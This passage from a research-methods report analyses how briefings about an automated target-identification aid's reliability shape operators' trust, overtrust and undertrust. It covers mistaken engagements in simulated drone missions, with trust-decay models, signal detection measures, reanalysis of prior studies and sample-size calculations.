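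The model also leaves out several things that matter for a study of mistaken engagements:

- Trust rises and falls at the same rate, although other researchers have found that it recovers slowly after a severe failure. The model therefore can't explain why low estimates lasted longer than high ones in the study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers.
- The operator judges the system only by how fast it covers new ground and has no memory of particular mistakes.
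- There is only one kind of trust, so a prime about scheduling can't affect trust in the map or the sensors separately.
- A busy operator does not lean on the scheduler more, though one participant wrote that it was easier to just trust it when a lot was happening.
- The destruction of targets does not appear in the model at all. It can estimate how long a difference in trust lasts, but not how many wrongful attacks result.

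### Counting evidence instead of forgetting it

Old impressions fade in Clare's model, but a Bayesian model that Wang and colleagues tested in 2018 assumes that people give every result equal weight, however old. Bayesian models describe how a starting belief should change as evidence comes in. In this one, the person treats the system's reliability as fixed and estimates it by counting successes and failures. A prime acts like imaginary results added to the count before the person sees any real ones.

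In a hypothetical case, one person hears that an aid is 90 percent reliable and another hears that it is 60 percent reliable. Each gives this information as much weight as ten results, so the first starts as if the aid had been correct 9 times out of 10, and the second as if it had been correct 6 times out of 10. Both then see 40 real results, of which 30 are correct. The first person's estimate is now 39 out of 50, or 78 percent, and the second's is 36 out of 50, or 72 percent. The difference has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 6.

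The delta rule, a simple model with forgetting, moves a person's estimate of an aid's reliability a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If the fraction is a tenth, an estimate of 90 percent drops to 81 percent after a single error. If two people see the same results, the difference between their estimates shrinks by a tenth each time, much as in Clare's equation.

| Results seen | Difference if all evidence counts equally | Difference with the delta rule |
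|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10.5 points |
| 20 | 10 points | 3.6 points |
| 40 | 6 points | 0.4 points |

The two models differ most after a long time. If people weigh all evidence equally, the briefing still has a small effect for as long as anyone is likely to measure it, whereas that effect soon becomes negligible if they forget.

Researchers later compared several such models using the judgments of 240 participants in the ship experiments. Weighting all results equally can't explain why the latest ones mattered so much. The best model overall was a two-speed delta rule, in which people normally learn slowly but switch to fast learning when the system's results are very different from what they expected. If so, a mild exaggeration in a briefing could last longer than a large one, because the system's performance would rarely be surprising enough to trigger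 fast learning. However, the best model varied a lot from person to person, so no single rate of decay will be right for a whole group of operators.

### Beliefs, trust ratings and actions

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a belief about reliability, a trust rating and the use of a system can change at different speeds. A belief can stay wrong for days without affecting use if the right and wrong beliefs lead to the same choice. For example, an operator who would be right 55 percent of the time without help has reason to follow the aid whether they think it is right 65 or 75 percent of the time. Use changes when a belief crosses the point where checking the aid seems worth the effort, and that point depends on how busy the operator is.

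How long a prime lasts probably also depends on the kind of message. People can compare a figure such as 90 percent with the results they see. A comment that a scheduler makes poor decisions is harder to disprove, especially when nobody scores its plans. This may be why the favourable MIT passage still affected trust ratings during the missions, while most participants in the ship experiments adjusted their estimates as results came in. But no study has compared a figure with a set of comments on the same system, so this explanation is untested.

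Even a prime that fades within minutes can matter if the operator has weapons, because a mistaken strike can't be undone, even if the operator's trust is well calibrated ten minutes later. Mayer and colleagues warned against treating a short-lived effect as unimportant, since a single error can be catastrophic in some fields.

In the MIT missions, strikes were banned for the first ten minutes, when a fading prime would be strongest. If the prime faded with a time constant of 300 seconds, the average difference in trust would be 43 percent of its starting value in the first ten minutes and 6 percent in the second ten. Any effect of that difference on the decision to fire would therefore fall mostly in the period when every strike was a mistake. To test this, an experimenter could record the time of every strike along with the operator's latest trust rating, and give half of the operators the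 same orders in a different sequence. If the prime causes mistakes only while it is fresh, the groups should differ in early strikes and hardly at all in late ones.

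## Counting mistaken engagements and testing the difference

An experimenter has to decide which strikes were mistakes before comparing early strikes with late ones. Clare's single count of mistaken attacks can't show whether the unfavourable passage made operators worse at recognising friends or worse at following orders. These two kinds of mistake are easy to separate if the software logs the right facts about each strike. The experimenter should define both before collecting data, because a definition chosen afterwards can favour the hoped-for result.

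### Sorting the errors

An operator who calls a friendly target hostile and attacks it makes an identification error. An operator who correctly recognises a hostile target but attacks it during a ban makes a rule error, having missed, forgotten or ignored an order. Recognition training might prevent identification errors, while clearer orders might prevent rule errors. An attack on a friendly target during a ban can belong to both categories, as long as it is counted only once in the total.

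Some strikes are harder to classify:

- **Unknown targets.** An operator who fires at one before intelligence reveals its allegiance may hit an enemy by luck. In a study of briefings this should count as a mistake, because a briefing can change how much evidence operators wait for, but not who is in the vehicle.
- **Strikes near a change of orders.** If the operator approves a strike just before a ban ends and the weapon lands just after, the time of approval should count, since that is when the operator made the decision.
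- **New bans.** If some operators get their orders in a different sequence, a ban may arrive after a period when firing was allowed. They need time to read it. The MIT groups took 12 to 27 seconds on average to answer a question in the chat window, so a grace period of about 30 seconds seems reasonable.

When software labels the targets, the experimenter also needs to know whether an error came from the software or the operator. The label alone can't show this, because an operator who agrees with a false label might have made the same mistake without it. The experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* separate the two by having people identify each target before they hear a robot's advice. A wrong first answer is the person's own error, but if a correct answer becomes wrong after bad advice, the machine contributed to it. However, answering first may change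 how people use advice, as the two versions of the soldier task suggest.

Recording whether the operator looked at the evidence also helps. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) distinguishes people who follow an alarm blindly from those who check it first. Both groups can accept a false label, but only the first relied on the software alone. Even blind acceptance is not always overtrust, since Schuler's participants gave up some accuracy to free their attention for a second task.

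### Errors out of how many?

The same number of mistaken engagements can give very different rates, depending on which scenarios are counted. In *Heart rate of fire*, Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) had 18 people go through video scenarios in a US Marine Corps shooting simulator. Participants shot at someone who was not hostile in 74 of the 541 scenarios in the data, or 14 percent. This mistake was possible only in the 409 scenarios that included non-hostile people, and among those the rate was 18 percent. Another analysis also excluded scenarios in which the participant did not fire, which left 297 and raised the rate to 25 percent.

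The 18 percent figure is the most useful for comparing briefings, because its denominator includes every scenario in which the error was possible and no others. The 25 percent figure leaves out scenarios in which operators saw a non-hostile person and correctly held their fire. A briefing that made operators more restrained would reduce both the errors and the scenarios in that figure's denominator, so the 25 percent rate might hardly change.

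A rate per mission is easy to understand but treats a mission with one mistake the same as a mission with five. A rate per target counts each mistake but ignores how many chances each operator had to make one. At MIT, an operator who found all the hostile targets in the first ten minutes had five chances to break the ban, while one who found them later had none. The best denominator for rule errors is therefore the number of hostile targets the operator found during the ban. For identification errors, it is the number of friendly targets found while firing was allowed, with any found during a ban reported separately.

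Experimenters also need to report how many hostile targets operators failed to attack. Otherwise, an operator who never fired would appear safest. A single error total isn't enough, because two systems with the same total can differ in how many mistaken attacks they propose. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) used an aid that searched sonar images for naval mines and had two settings. In every 100 images, half of them with mines, one setting gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, while the other gave 12 false alarms and missed 5. Both settings made 17 errors, but if the aid had been choosing targets to attack, the second would have proposed twice as many mistaken attacks.

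### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory uses the two kinds of error to measure separately how well an operator tells hostile vehicles from friendly ones and how willing they are to fire. It assumes that each vehicle gives the operator an impression of how hostile it is. Hostile vehicles look more hostile on average, but some friendly vehicles look more hostile than some enemy ones. The operator fires when the impression exceeds a threshold.

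An attack on a hostile target is a hit, and an attack on a friendly one is a false alarm. The calculation starts with two rates:

- Hit rate: H = hostile targets attacked / all hostile targets the operator could have attacked
- False-alarm rate: F = friendly targets attacked / all friendly targets the operator could have attacked

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d prime") and criterion (c):

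- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 percent becomes 0, and 84.1 percent becomes 1 because 84.1 percent of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion.

A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell friend from foe at all, and higher values mean better discrimination. A criterion of 0 favours neither response. A negative criterion means the operator is quick to fire, and a positive one means the operator wants more evidence before firing.

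The table shows four hypothetical groups of operators, three of which have each read a different message. The figures for message A come from Stanislaw and Todorov's example.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Message A | 93.3% | 30.9% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Message B | 69.1% | 6.7% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
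| Message C | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

For message A, d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and c is −(1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5.

Messages A and C both nearly double the false-alarm rate, but for different reasons that can't be distinguished by counting only attacks on friendly vehicles. Message A makes operators readier to fire, so they also hit more enemies, but they can still tell friend from foe as well as before. Message C makes them worse at telling the two apart. Asking for more evidence before each strike could undo the effect of message A, but after message C it would reduce false alarms only by letting even more enemies go.

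There is some evidence that messages given before a task can affect how readily people give a response, rather than how well they tell cases apart. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a 1976 analysis in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors affected how willing they were to convict, but not how well they distinguished the guilty from the innocent. In the mine-detection experiment by Knocton and colleagues, half of the 70 participants were told the aid's false-alarm rate before each block of images. Participants who did not know the rate became slightly more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms (their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01), while those who knew it hardly changed. The information had no detectable effect on sensitivity.

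Both measures can also change together. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024), 79 soldiers decided whether to shoot approaching figures in virtual reality, using only the figures' camouflage to tell friend from foe. When the researchers made the patterns more alike, the false-alarm rate rose from about 12 to 28 percent. The soldiers became both worse at telling the patterns apart and readier to shoot.

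The formulas fail when an operator makes no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of hostile and friendly targets. However, this correction strongly affects the result when there are few targets. A perfect operator would have a d′ of about 2.8 with five hostile and five friendly targets, as in an MIT mission, but about 5.2 with 100 of each.

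The measures also depend on the assumption that operators' impressions of friendly and hostile vehicles vary equally. If they don't, a change in willingness to fire can look like a change in sensitivity. An experimenter can check the assumption by also having operators rate how sure they are that each target is hostile, since decisions to fire or hold fire aren't enough on their own.

Rule errors need a separate calculation, in which a hit is an attack on a hostile target when firing is allowed and a false alarm is an attack on one during a ban. A low d′ means the operator does not distinguish well between the two periods, perhaps because they missed an order.

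### Reconstructing the MIT counts

Clare's statistics show how the 14 missions with mistaken attacks were split among the three groups. A chi-squared test measures how far the actual counts depart from an even split, which would be 4.67 missions per group. Counts of 11, 2 and 1 give (11 − 4.67)² / 4.67 + (2 − 4.67)² / 4.67 + (1 − 4.67)² / 4.67 = 13.0, the figure Clare reports. The comparisons between pairs of groups show that the control group had 2 and the positive group had 1.

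The number of targets can be worked out too. No mission had more than two mistaken attacks, and only one combination fits the averages, the standard deviations and the main test result (14.611):

| | Negative passage | No passage | Positive passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions with a mistake (of 32) | 11 (34%) | 2 (6%) | 1 (3%) |
| Missions with two mistakes | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Targets destroyed by mistake | 16 | 3 | 2 |
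| Mistakes per 100 targets found | 5.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Hostile targets not correctly destroyed, per mission (of 5) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The negative group did worst by every measure, so the choice of denominator doesn't explain the result. The group also didn't make more correct strikes, which it would have if the passage had only made operators readier to fire.

But the 21 mistaken strikes could have been attacks on friendly targets or early attacks on real enemies, so these totals don't show whether the negative group was worse at telling friend from foe. If all the mistakes were attacks on friendly targets, the negative group attacked 16 of the 160 friendly targets on its maps, or 10 percent, and the control group 3 of 160, or 2 percent. Combined with their hit rates of 58 and 62 percent, this gives a d′ of about 1.5 for the negative group and 2.4 for the control group, a large difference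 in sensitivity. If all the mistakes were early attacks on real enemies, nobody destroyed a friendly target and the groups differed only in how well they obeyed the ban.

Clare's tests also counted missions, but counting people is safer because an operator who misunderstood the rules in the first mission could easily do so again in the second. The negative group's 11 missions with mistaken engagements came from 6 to 11 of its 16 operators. One operator in the positive group made a mistake, as did one or two in the control group.

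Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives these p-values:

| Operators in the negative group who made a mistake | p, compared with 1 of 16 | p, compared with 2 of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| 11 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |

The evidence therefore ranges from very strong to weak, depending on how many operators made the mistakes. If mistakes fell on missions at random, the 11 missions with mistakes would come from about 9 operators on average. The number would be lower if some operators tended to repeat their mistakes. Anyone with the mission logs could settle this by counting the operators.

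Clare also had not predicted the difference, which was one of 24 outcomes on which the thesis compared the three groups. With 24 tests at the 5 percent level, about one should be significant by chance even if the passages had no effect. A strict correction divides the 5 percent by 24, which lowers the threshold to about 0.002. Clare's original result (p = 0.001) would still be significant. If we count people instead of missions, the comparison with the positive group would be significant only if 10 or 11 people in the negative group had made mistakes. This correction is stricter than necessary when the outcomes are related, as many of these were, but an unpredicted result needs some correction.

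The low count in the positive group also calls for caution. If 1 operator in 16 makes a mistake, the true share could plausibly be as high as 30 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. The experiment therefore can't show that the favourable passage was safe.

The difference probably justifies another experiment, but it is not strong enough to treat as an established effect of unfavourable briefings.

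### How many operators to recruit

A new experiment needs enough people to have a good chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of a significant result. For two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ of the operators make a mistake, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

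Here p̄ is the average of the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. For shares of 34 and 6 percent, the top of the fraction is about 2.41 and the bottom is 0.078, which gives 31 operators.

| Share of operators who make a mistake | Operators per group | Operators per group with Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 34% and 6% | about 31 | about 38 |
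| 20% and 6% | about 89 | about 103 |
| 10% and 5% | about 434 | about 474 |

The first row is the most optimistic. With 16 people in each group, an experiment would have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting even a difference between 34 and 6 percent. Significant differences found in small experiments also tend to be larger than the true ones, because smaller differences would not have reached significance, so it would be unwise to assume that the next experiment will find a difference as large as the one at MIT.

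Samples in the hundreds are possible but rare. *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* tested how information from a dispatcher affected 306 police officers in a firearms simulator. Even a sample of that size would be too small to detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent with one yes-or-no result per person. Experimenters should also allow for lost data. Biggs and colleagues started with 25 people and had usable data from 18. With similar losses, a study that needs 31 people per group would have to recruit about 43 per group.

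### More decisions from each person

Collecting more decisions from each operator reduces the number of operators needed, but less than proportionally, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between those decisions is ρ, then m decisions from one person are equivalent to about m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent decisions.

If ρ is 0.1, 100 decisions by one operator provide as much information as 100 / 10.9, or about 9, independent decisions. Detecting a difference between error rates of 10 and 5 percent per decision would then take about 47 operators per group instead of 434. Increasing the number of decisions to 1,000 would reduce this only to 44, so beyond a certain point it is better to recruit more operators than to add decisions. The value of 0.1 is only an example, and a pilot study can provide a better estimate.

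The number of chances to make the error matters most. In a shooting drill in *Examining cognition in action*, people faced 25 targets they should shoot and 5 they should not, so each person's error rate could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Cantelon and colleagues had only 15 decisions per session to divide between friends and foes at different levels of clarity. Knocton and colleagues did better, with 50 images containing a mine and 50 without one in each block that used the aid.

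An even split between friends and enemies is efficient but may not be realistic. Biggs and colleagues made firing the right response in 25 of 32 scenarios so that participants would get into the habit of shooting. A group that sees mostly enemies may fire more readily at friends, so every group should see the same mix and, if possible, one similar to what operators will meet in the field.

Shooting at an image is also easier when nothing is at stake. Cantelon and colleagues tried to raise the stakes by giving soldiers an electric shock for each error in one session and a harmless vibration in the other. The shocks changed neither sensitivity nor criterion. This is weak evidence that low stakes don't matter, because the soldiers reported little anxiety in either session.

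### Planning the analysis

Once there are several decisions per person, the analysis has to take account of who made them. Biggs and colleagues pooled the scenarios of 18 people as if each were independent, which is the same problem as in Clare's tests. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models, which treat decisions as grouped within people. A simple version is:

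z(probability of firing) = −c + d′ × x + u

Here x is +½ for a hostile target and −½ for a friendly one, and u is the operator's tendency to fire more or less than average. The experimenter lets both c and d′ differ between briefings. If c changes, the briefing has affected willingness to fire, and if d′ changes, it has affected the ability to tell friend from foe. With enough decisions, the model can also include a separate d′ for each operator. The model should also include mission order, because there was weak evidence at MIT that mistakes differed between the first and second missions (p = 0.085).

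Before the first session, the experimenter should publish a plan that names one main outcome, such as the false-alarm rate for friendly targets while firing is allowed. The plan should also state the predicted direction of the effect, the number of operators, the rules for excluding data and the few other outcomes the experimenter will test. The results can still include other findings, marked as unplanned.

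A practical design would have two parts, both after the briefing. In one, operators would make about 100 quick decisions about images, which would provide most of the statistical power. In the other, they would run a full mission with changing orders, which would show whether they make the same kinds of error while also managing drones. Because the briefing's priming effect may fade during the first part, half of the operators should do the mission first.

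## What too much and too little trust do to target decisions

Software that labels vehicles as hostile or friendly can mislead an operator directly, unlike the MIT scheduler. A briefing that misstates the software's accuracy can therefore change who gets attacked.

Suppose an operator's drones find 400 vehicles, of which 120 (30 percent) are hostile and 280 are friendly. The software labels 75 percent of each kind correctly, so it labels 90 of the hostile vehicles and 70 of the friendly ones "hostile". Of the 160 vehicles with that label, 90 are hostile, so a "hostile" label is right 56 percent of the time.

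An operator who believes the software is 90 percent accurate would expect 108 correct "hostile" labels and 28 false ones, and so a 79 percent chance that a labelled vehicle is hostile. One who believes it is 60 percent accurate would expect 72 correct labels and 112 false ones, which gives a 39 percent chance. If operators fire only when they are at least 70 percent sure, only the first operator fires on the label alone. That operator attacks all 160 vehicles labelled hostile, and 44 percent of the attacks hit friendly ones.

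The low figure leads to a different mistake. Suppose operators can also inspect vehicles on camera and judge 90 percent of them correctly. The software labels 48 of the 400 vehicles "friendly" when they look hostile to the operator. Of these, 27 are hostile and 21 are friendly, so the true probability that such a vehicle is hostile is again 56 percent. An operator who believes the 60 percent figure puts that probability at 72 percent and fires.

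| Estimated probability that the vehicle is hostile | Believes 60% | Knows the true 75% | Believes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software says "hostile", operator does not look | 39%, holds fire | 56%, holds fire | **79%, fires** |
| Software says "friendly", operator's look says "hostile" | **72%, fires** | 56%, holds fire | 30%, holds fire |

In this example, overtrust is harmful because it makes a second look seem unnecessary. If the operator who believed the 90 percent figure had looked at a vehicle labelled "hostile" and thought it friendly, the estimate would have dropped from 79 to 30 percent. Undertrust leads to harm when the operator looks and then overrides a correct warning.

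Whether the exaggeration leads to deaths also depends on the share of vehicles in the area that are hostile. If only 10 percent were hostile, even the operator who believed the 90 percent figure would give a vehicle labeled "hostile" a 50 percent chance of being hostile and hold fire.

An operator who is told the correct figure, "75 percent accurate", may misread it as a 75 percent chance that a vehicle labelled "hostile" is hostile. That is above the threshold, so this operator would attack the same 160 vehicles as the one who believed the exaggerated figure.

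### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

People can defer to a machine even when its advice is worthless. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments, one with 135 students and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, and each photograph had a symbol marking either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

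The robot's assessments were random, and it disagreed with participants in half of the rounds. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. They reversed the decision to fire or withdraw about as often (62 and 67 percent). When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer.

In the first experiment, participants' initial identifications were right 72 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65 to 41 percent. (The second drop looks slightly too large. Given how often people changed their answers, accuracy should have stayed at about 45 percent or above, unless their first answers happened to be better in the rounds where the robot then disagreed.)

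UC Merced's news release, *Study* (2024), describes the result as a fall in accuracy from about 70 to about 50 percent in participants' final choices. But that drop applies only to the rounds with disagreement. Across all rounds of the first experiment, final accuracy would have been about 63 percent.

Participants often deferred to the robot even though it had told them that it was fallible and that the decisions were theirs. The researchers had also shown them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously. A general warning like this still leaves room for a lot of deference, but every participant received it, so the experiments can't show whether people would have deferred even more often without it.

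Participants also had reasons to trust the robot despite the warning. The robot said that it could process images like these, and the researchers had programmed it to agree with the participant in the practice round. Participants never found out during the task whether the robot was right. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own 2.9.

Someone with those beliefs has a good reason to switch, just as the operator who believes the 90 percent figure has a good reason to fire. A briefing would therefore have to correct the mistaken belief. Saying only that the robot "can be wrong" doesn't do this, because that is true both of a machine that is right 99 percent of the time and of one that guesses. If participants had known that the robot was right only half of the time, they could have worked out that its opinion was worth nothing. Comparing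 groups that hear this figure, the general caution, or no warning would show the effect of each kind of warning.

In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. A briefing about the machine may therefore influence operators most in the cases they find hardest.

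The advice was less likely to change an initial judgement of "ally" than one of "enemy", and the difference was larger for the decision to fire. The statistical models imply that the odds of reversing that decision were about twice as high for people who had first judged the target to be an enemy. The researchers interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. They had told participants that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so withdrawing was not a safe choice.

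If the same holds in the field, operators would be more likely to follow bad advice to hold fire than bad advice to attack. That would give only a little protection against mistaken engagements, since participants still often deferred to the robot when it identified an enemy and they had seen an ally. Counting only mistaken attacks would also miss much of the effect of overtrust, because it would leave out the enemies that operators correctly identified and then didn't attack.

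The task tested memory for symbols, and the researchers did not intend it to resemble military target identification. A trained operator studying a vehicle on camera has more evidence and may be harder to sway.

People can copy a machine's arbitrary choice when they have no useful evidence. Klichowski (2020), in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,500 people online to imagine a police officer who has one minute to work out which of six people is a terrorist. The only clues were how many Facebook friends each had and how often they posted. Person C was average in both respects, and 35 percent of participants who read that an AI had chosen C picked C too, while almost nobody did otherwise. In a second experiment, 55 students watched a robot choose C, and over 85 percent agreed with it.

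Online participants who copied the AI said they trusted it or thought it did not make mistakes. This fits the idea that high expectations lead to deference, but people may also invent such reasons after choosing. The task also had no right answer that participants could have found by looking harder, so it provides little information about operators who can check the evidence.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

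Better evidence on military users comes from an aircraft-identification task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, run by two of the same researchers. The cadets did the task in 2025.

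Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as having either "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". They randomized whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy and served only to prime participants.

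The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still under test (p < 0.001). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The young civilians changed theirs about equally often after both descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the cadets switched less than the civilians in both sets of figures.

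Paying attention to testing is sensible because well-tested systems are usually better, but it also means a false claim about testing could influence officers more than civilians. The effect was only about four percentage points, though, and it came from a single sentence about a system the cadets had never used.

In the full nine-country survey, the favourable description also led to slightly more switching. When the adviser was an AI, the difference came mainly from people who already trusted AI more than average. Other people's general opinion of AI seemed to matter more than what they read about this particular system. If operators are similar, a reassuring briefing will mostly affect those who already trust AI, and experimenters should measure general trust in AI before giving the prime.

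In that survey, people with a moderate background in AI switched most often on its advice, about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with very little background and about 16 percent for those with the most. Some knowledge may give people enough confidence to use a machine before they know where it fails.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

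Both rates are far below those in the robot experiments. One reason is that the robot rates covered only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant, whereas here the AI sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the participant, leaving no different answer to switch to. Participants could also compare the aircraft with a guide instead of relying on a memory that lasted less than a second, which probably lowered the rates further.

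Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more resistant, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who are close to guessing have less reason to stick to their answers. The difference in resistance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. However, chatbots became familiar during the three years between the surveys, and no adjustment can remove any effect of that.

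Professional experience doesn't always protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. But it also describes a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation hadn't flagged. Cadets are at the start of their careers, so their results may not apply to a sergeant who has used the same system daily for five years.

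### Telling operators how accurate the system is

Giving operators the correct figure for the system's reliability is an obvious remedy for both too much and too little trust. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), which reports an experiment for the US Air Force, found that this improved operators' trust more than it improved their decisions.

The 161 students in the experiment each supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled the vehicles in the drones' photographs as "enemy" or "friendly", and the students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For half of the students, all four drones' labels were always correct. For the others, one drone's labels were correct only 70 percent of the time. Half of the students in each group learned the drones' accuracy beforehand and found out after each decision whether they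 had been right.

Students who had one poor drone among their four and no information trusted all four about equally and checked them about equally often. The poor drone had lowered their trust in the other three, which never made a mistake. Students who had the information trusted the poor drone less and the good ones more, as they should have, but they identified targets only slightly better than the uninformed students.

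An operator can know which source is unreliable and still make nearly as many mistakes as one who doesn't. Perhaps the students could not do better than the unreliable drone in 2.5 seconds, so knowing that it made errors did not help them find those errors. Shaw concluded that even perfect knowledge of a system's performance may not stop one bad component from affecting how people use the others. The informed students received both the advance figures and the feedback, so it is unclear which improved trust.

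Canadian military researchers tested how knowing a target-detection aid's reliability and bias affects a rifleman's decisions. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, soldiers learned before the test how reliable the aid was, usually between 50 and 100 percent, and how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, reported that people who knew the direction of the aid's bias identified targets more in line with it. Participants also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias.

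Following an aid's bias more closely isn't necessarily an improvement. If an aid labels too many people as hostile, an operator who knows this should want more evidence before accepting a "hostile" label. An operator who instead starts to see more enemies has adopted the aid's bias. In the mine-detection experiment by Knocton and colleagues, by contrast, disclosure seemed to keep people's standards steady when the aid began giving more false alarms. The two results show that disclosing a bias does not reliably correct it, so experimenters should check which way people's decisions move.

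### Rejected warnings, missed enemies and lost time

Undertrust is harder to see than overtrust because operators who ignore good advice often have a plausible reason. They may be confident in their own answer, which is sometimes right.

Kahn and colleagues reported that the cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds and the civilians did so in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. If these figures are right, undertrust is the bigger problem for both groups, and whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice.

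But the published counts suggest that the measure is flawed. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which gives about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper's total is 516, which is so close that it must include most of the rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The true rejection rate can be calculated only from rounds in which the AI was right and the cadet's first answer was wrong.

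Stronger evidence of undertrust comes from an experiment with professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's evidence and their own as independent, although the two overlapped.

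The second error also matters for target identification, because dust or camouflage can make a friendly vehicle look hostile to both the software and the operator. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems. An operator could therefore trust the software too little when it disagrees and be too sure of the identification when it agrees. Radiologists don't make decisions under fire, so these errors may be larger or smaller in combat, but the same reasoning applies.

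Undertrust does more harm as the software gets better. Suppose the software in the opening example is 90 percent accurate but the operator believes it is 60 percent accurate. It labels 136 vehicles "hostile", of which 108 are enemies, so each label has a 79 percent chance of being right, which passes the threshold for firing. The operator puts that chance at 39 percent and inspects all 136 vehicles before deciding whether to fire. At 20 seconds each, the inspections take 45 minutes, more than twice as long as one of Clare's missions.

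Some of that checking is worthwhile, since it could save many of the 28 falsely labelled friendly vehicles. Whether the delay is a mistake depends on what else happens in those 45 minutes. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* lists the possible harms. Enemies mistaken for friends can manoeuvre freely, which endangers a force's own troops and wastes opportunities to attack. When soldiers can't identify a target with enough confidence, the whole operation may have to pause.

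Speed is also a main reason armed forces want this software. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used a system called Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Operators lose much of the time such a system saves if they repeat each identification by hand, but if they never check its output, they may pass on its errors faster.

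Using an identification aid doesn't necessarily slow soldiers down. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve US military police soldiers fired live ammunition at targets while wearing goggles that dimmed their vision. Their rifles carried an identification system that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. The system produced no practical increase in their average reaction time, and its reliability had no significant effect on how many hostile targets they missed. With only twelve soldiers, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The study also measured single shots rather than the strain of checking labels for hours.

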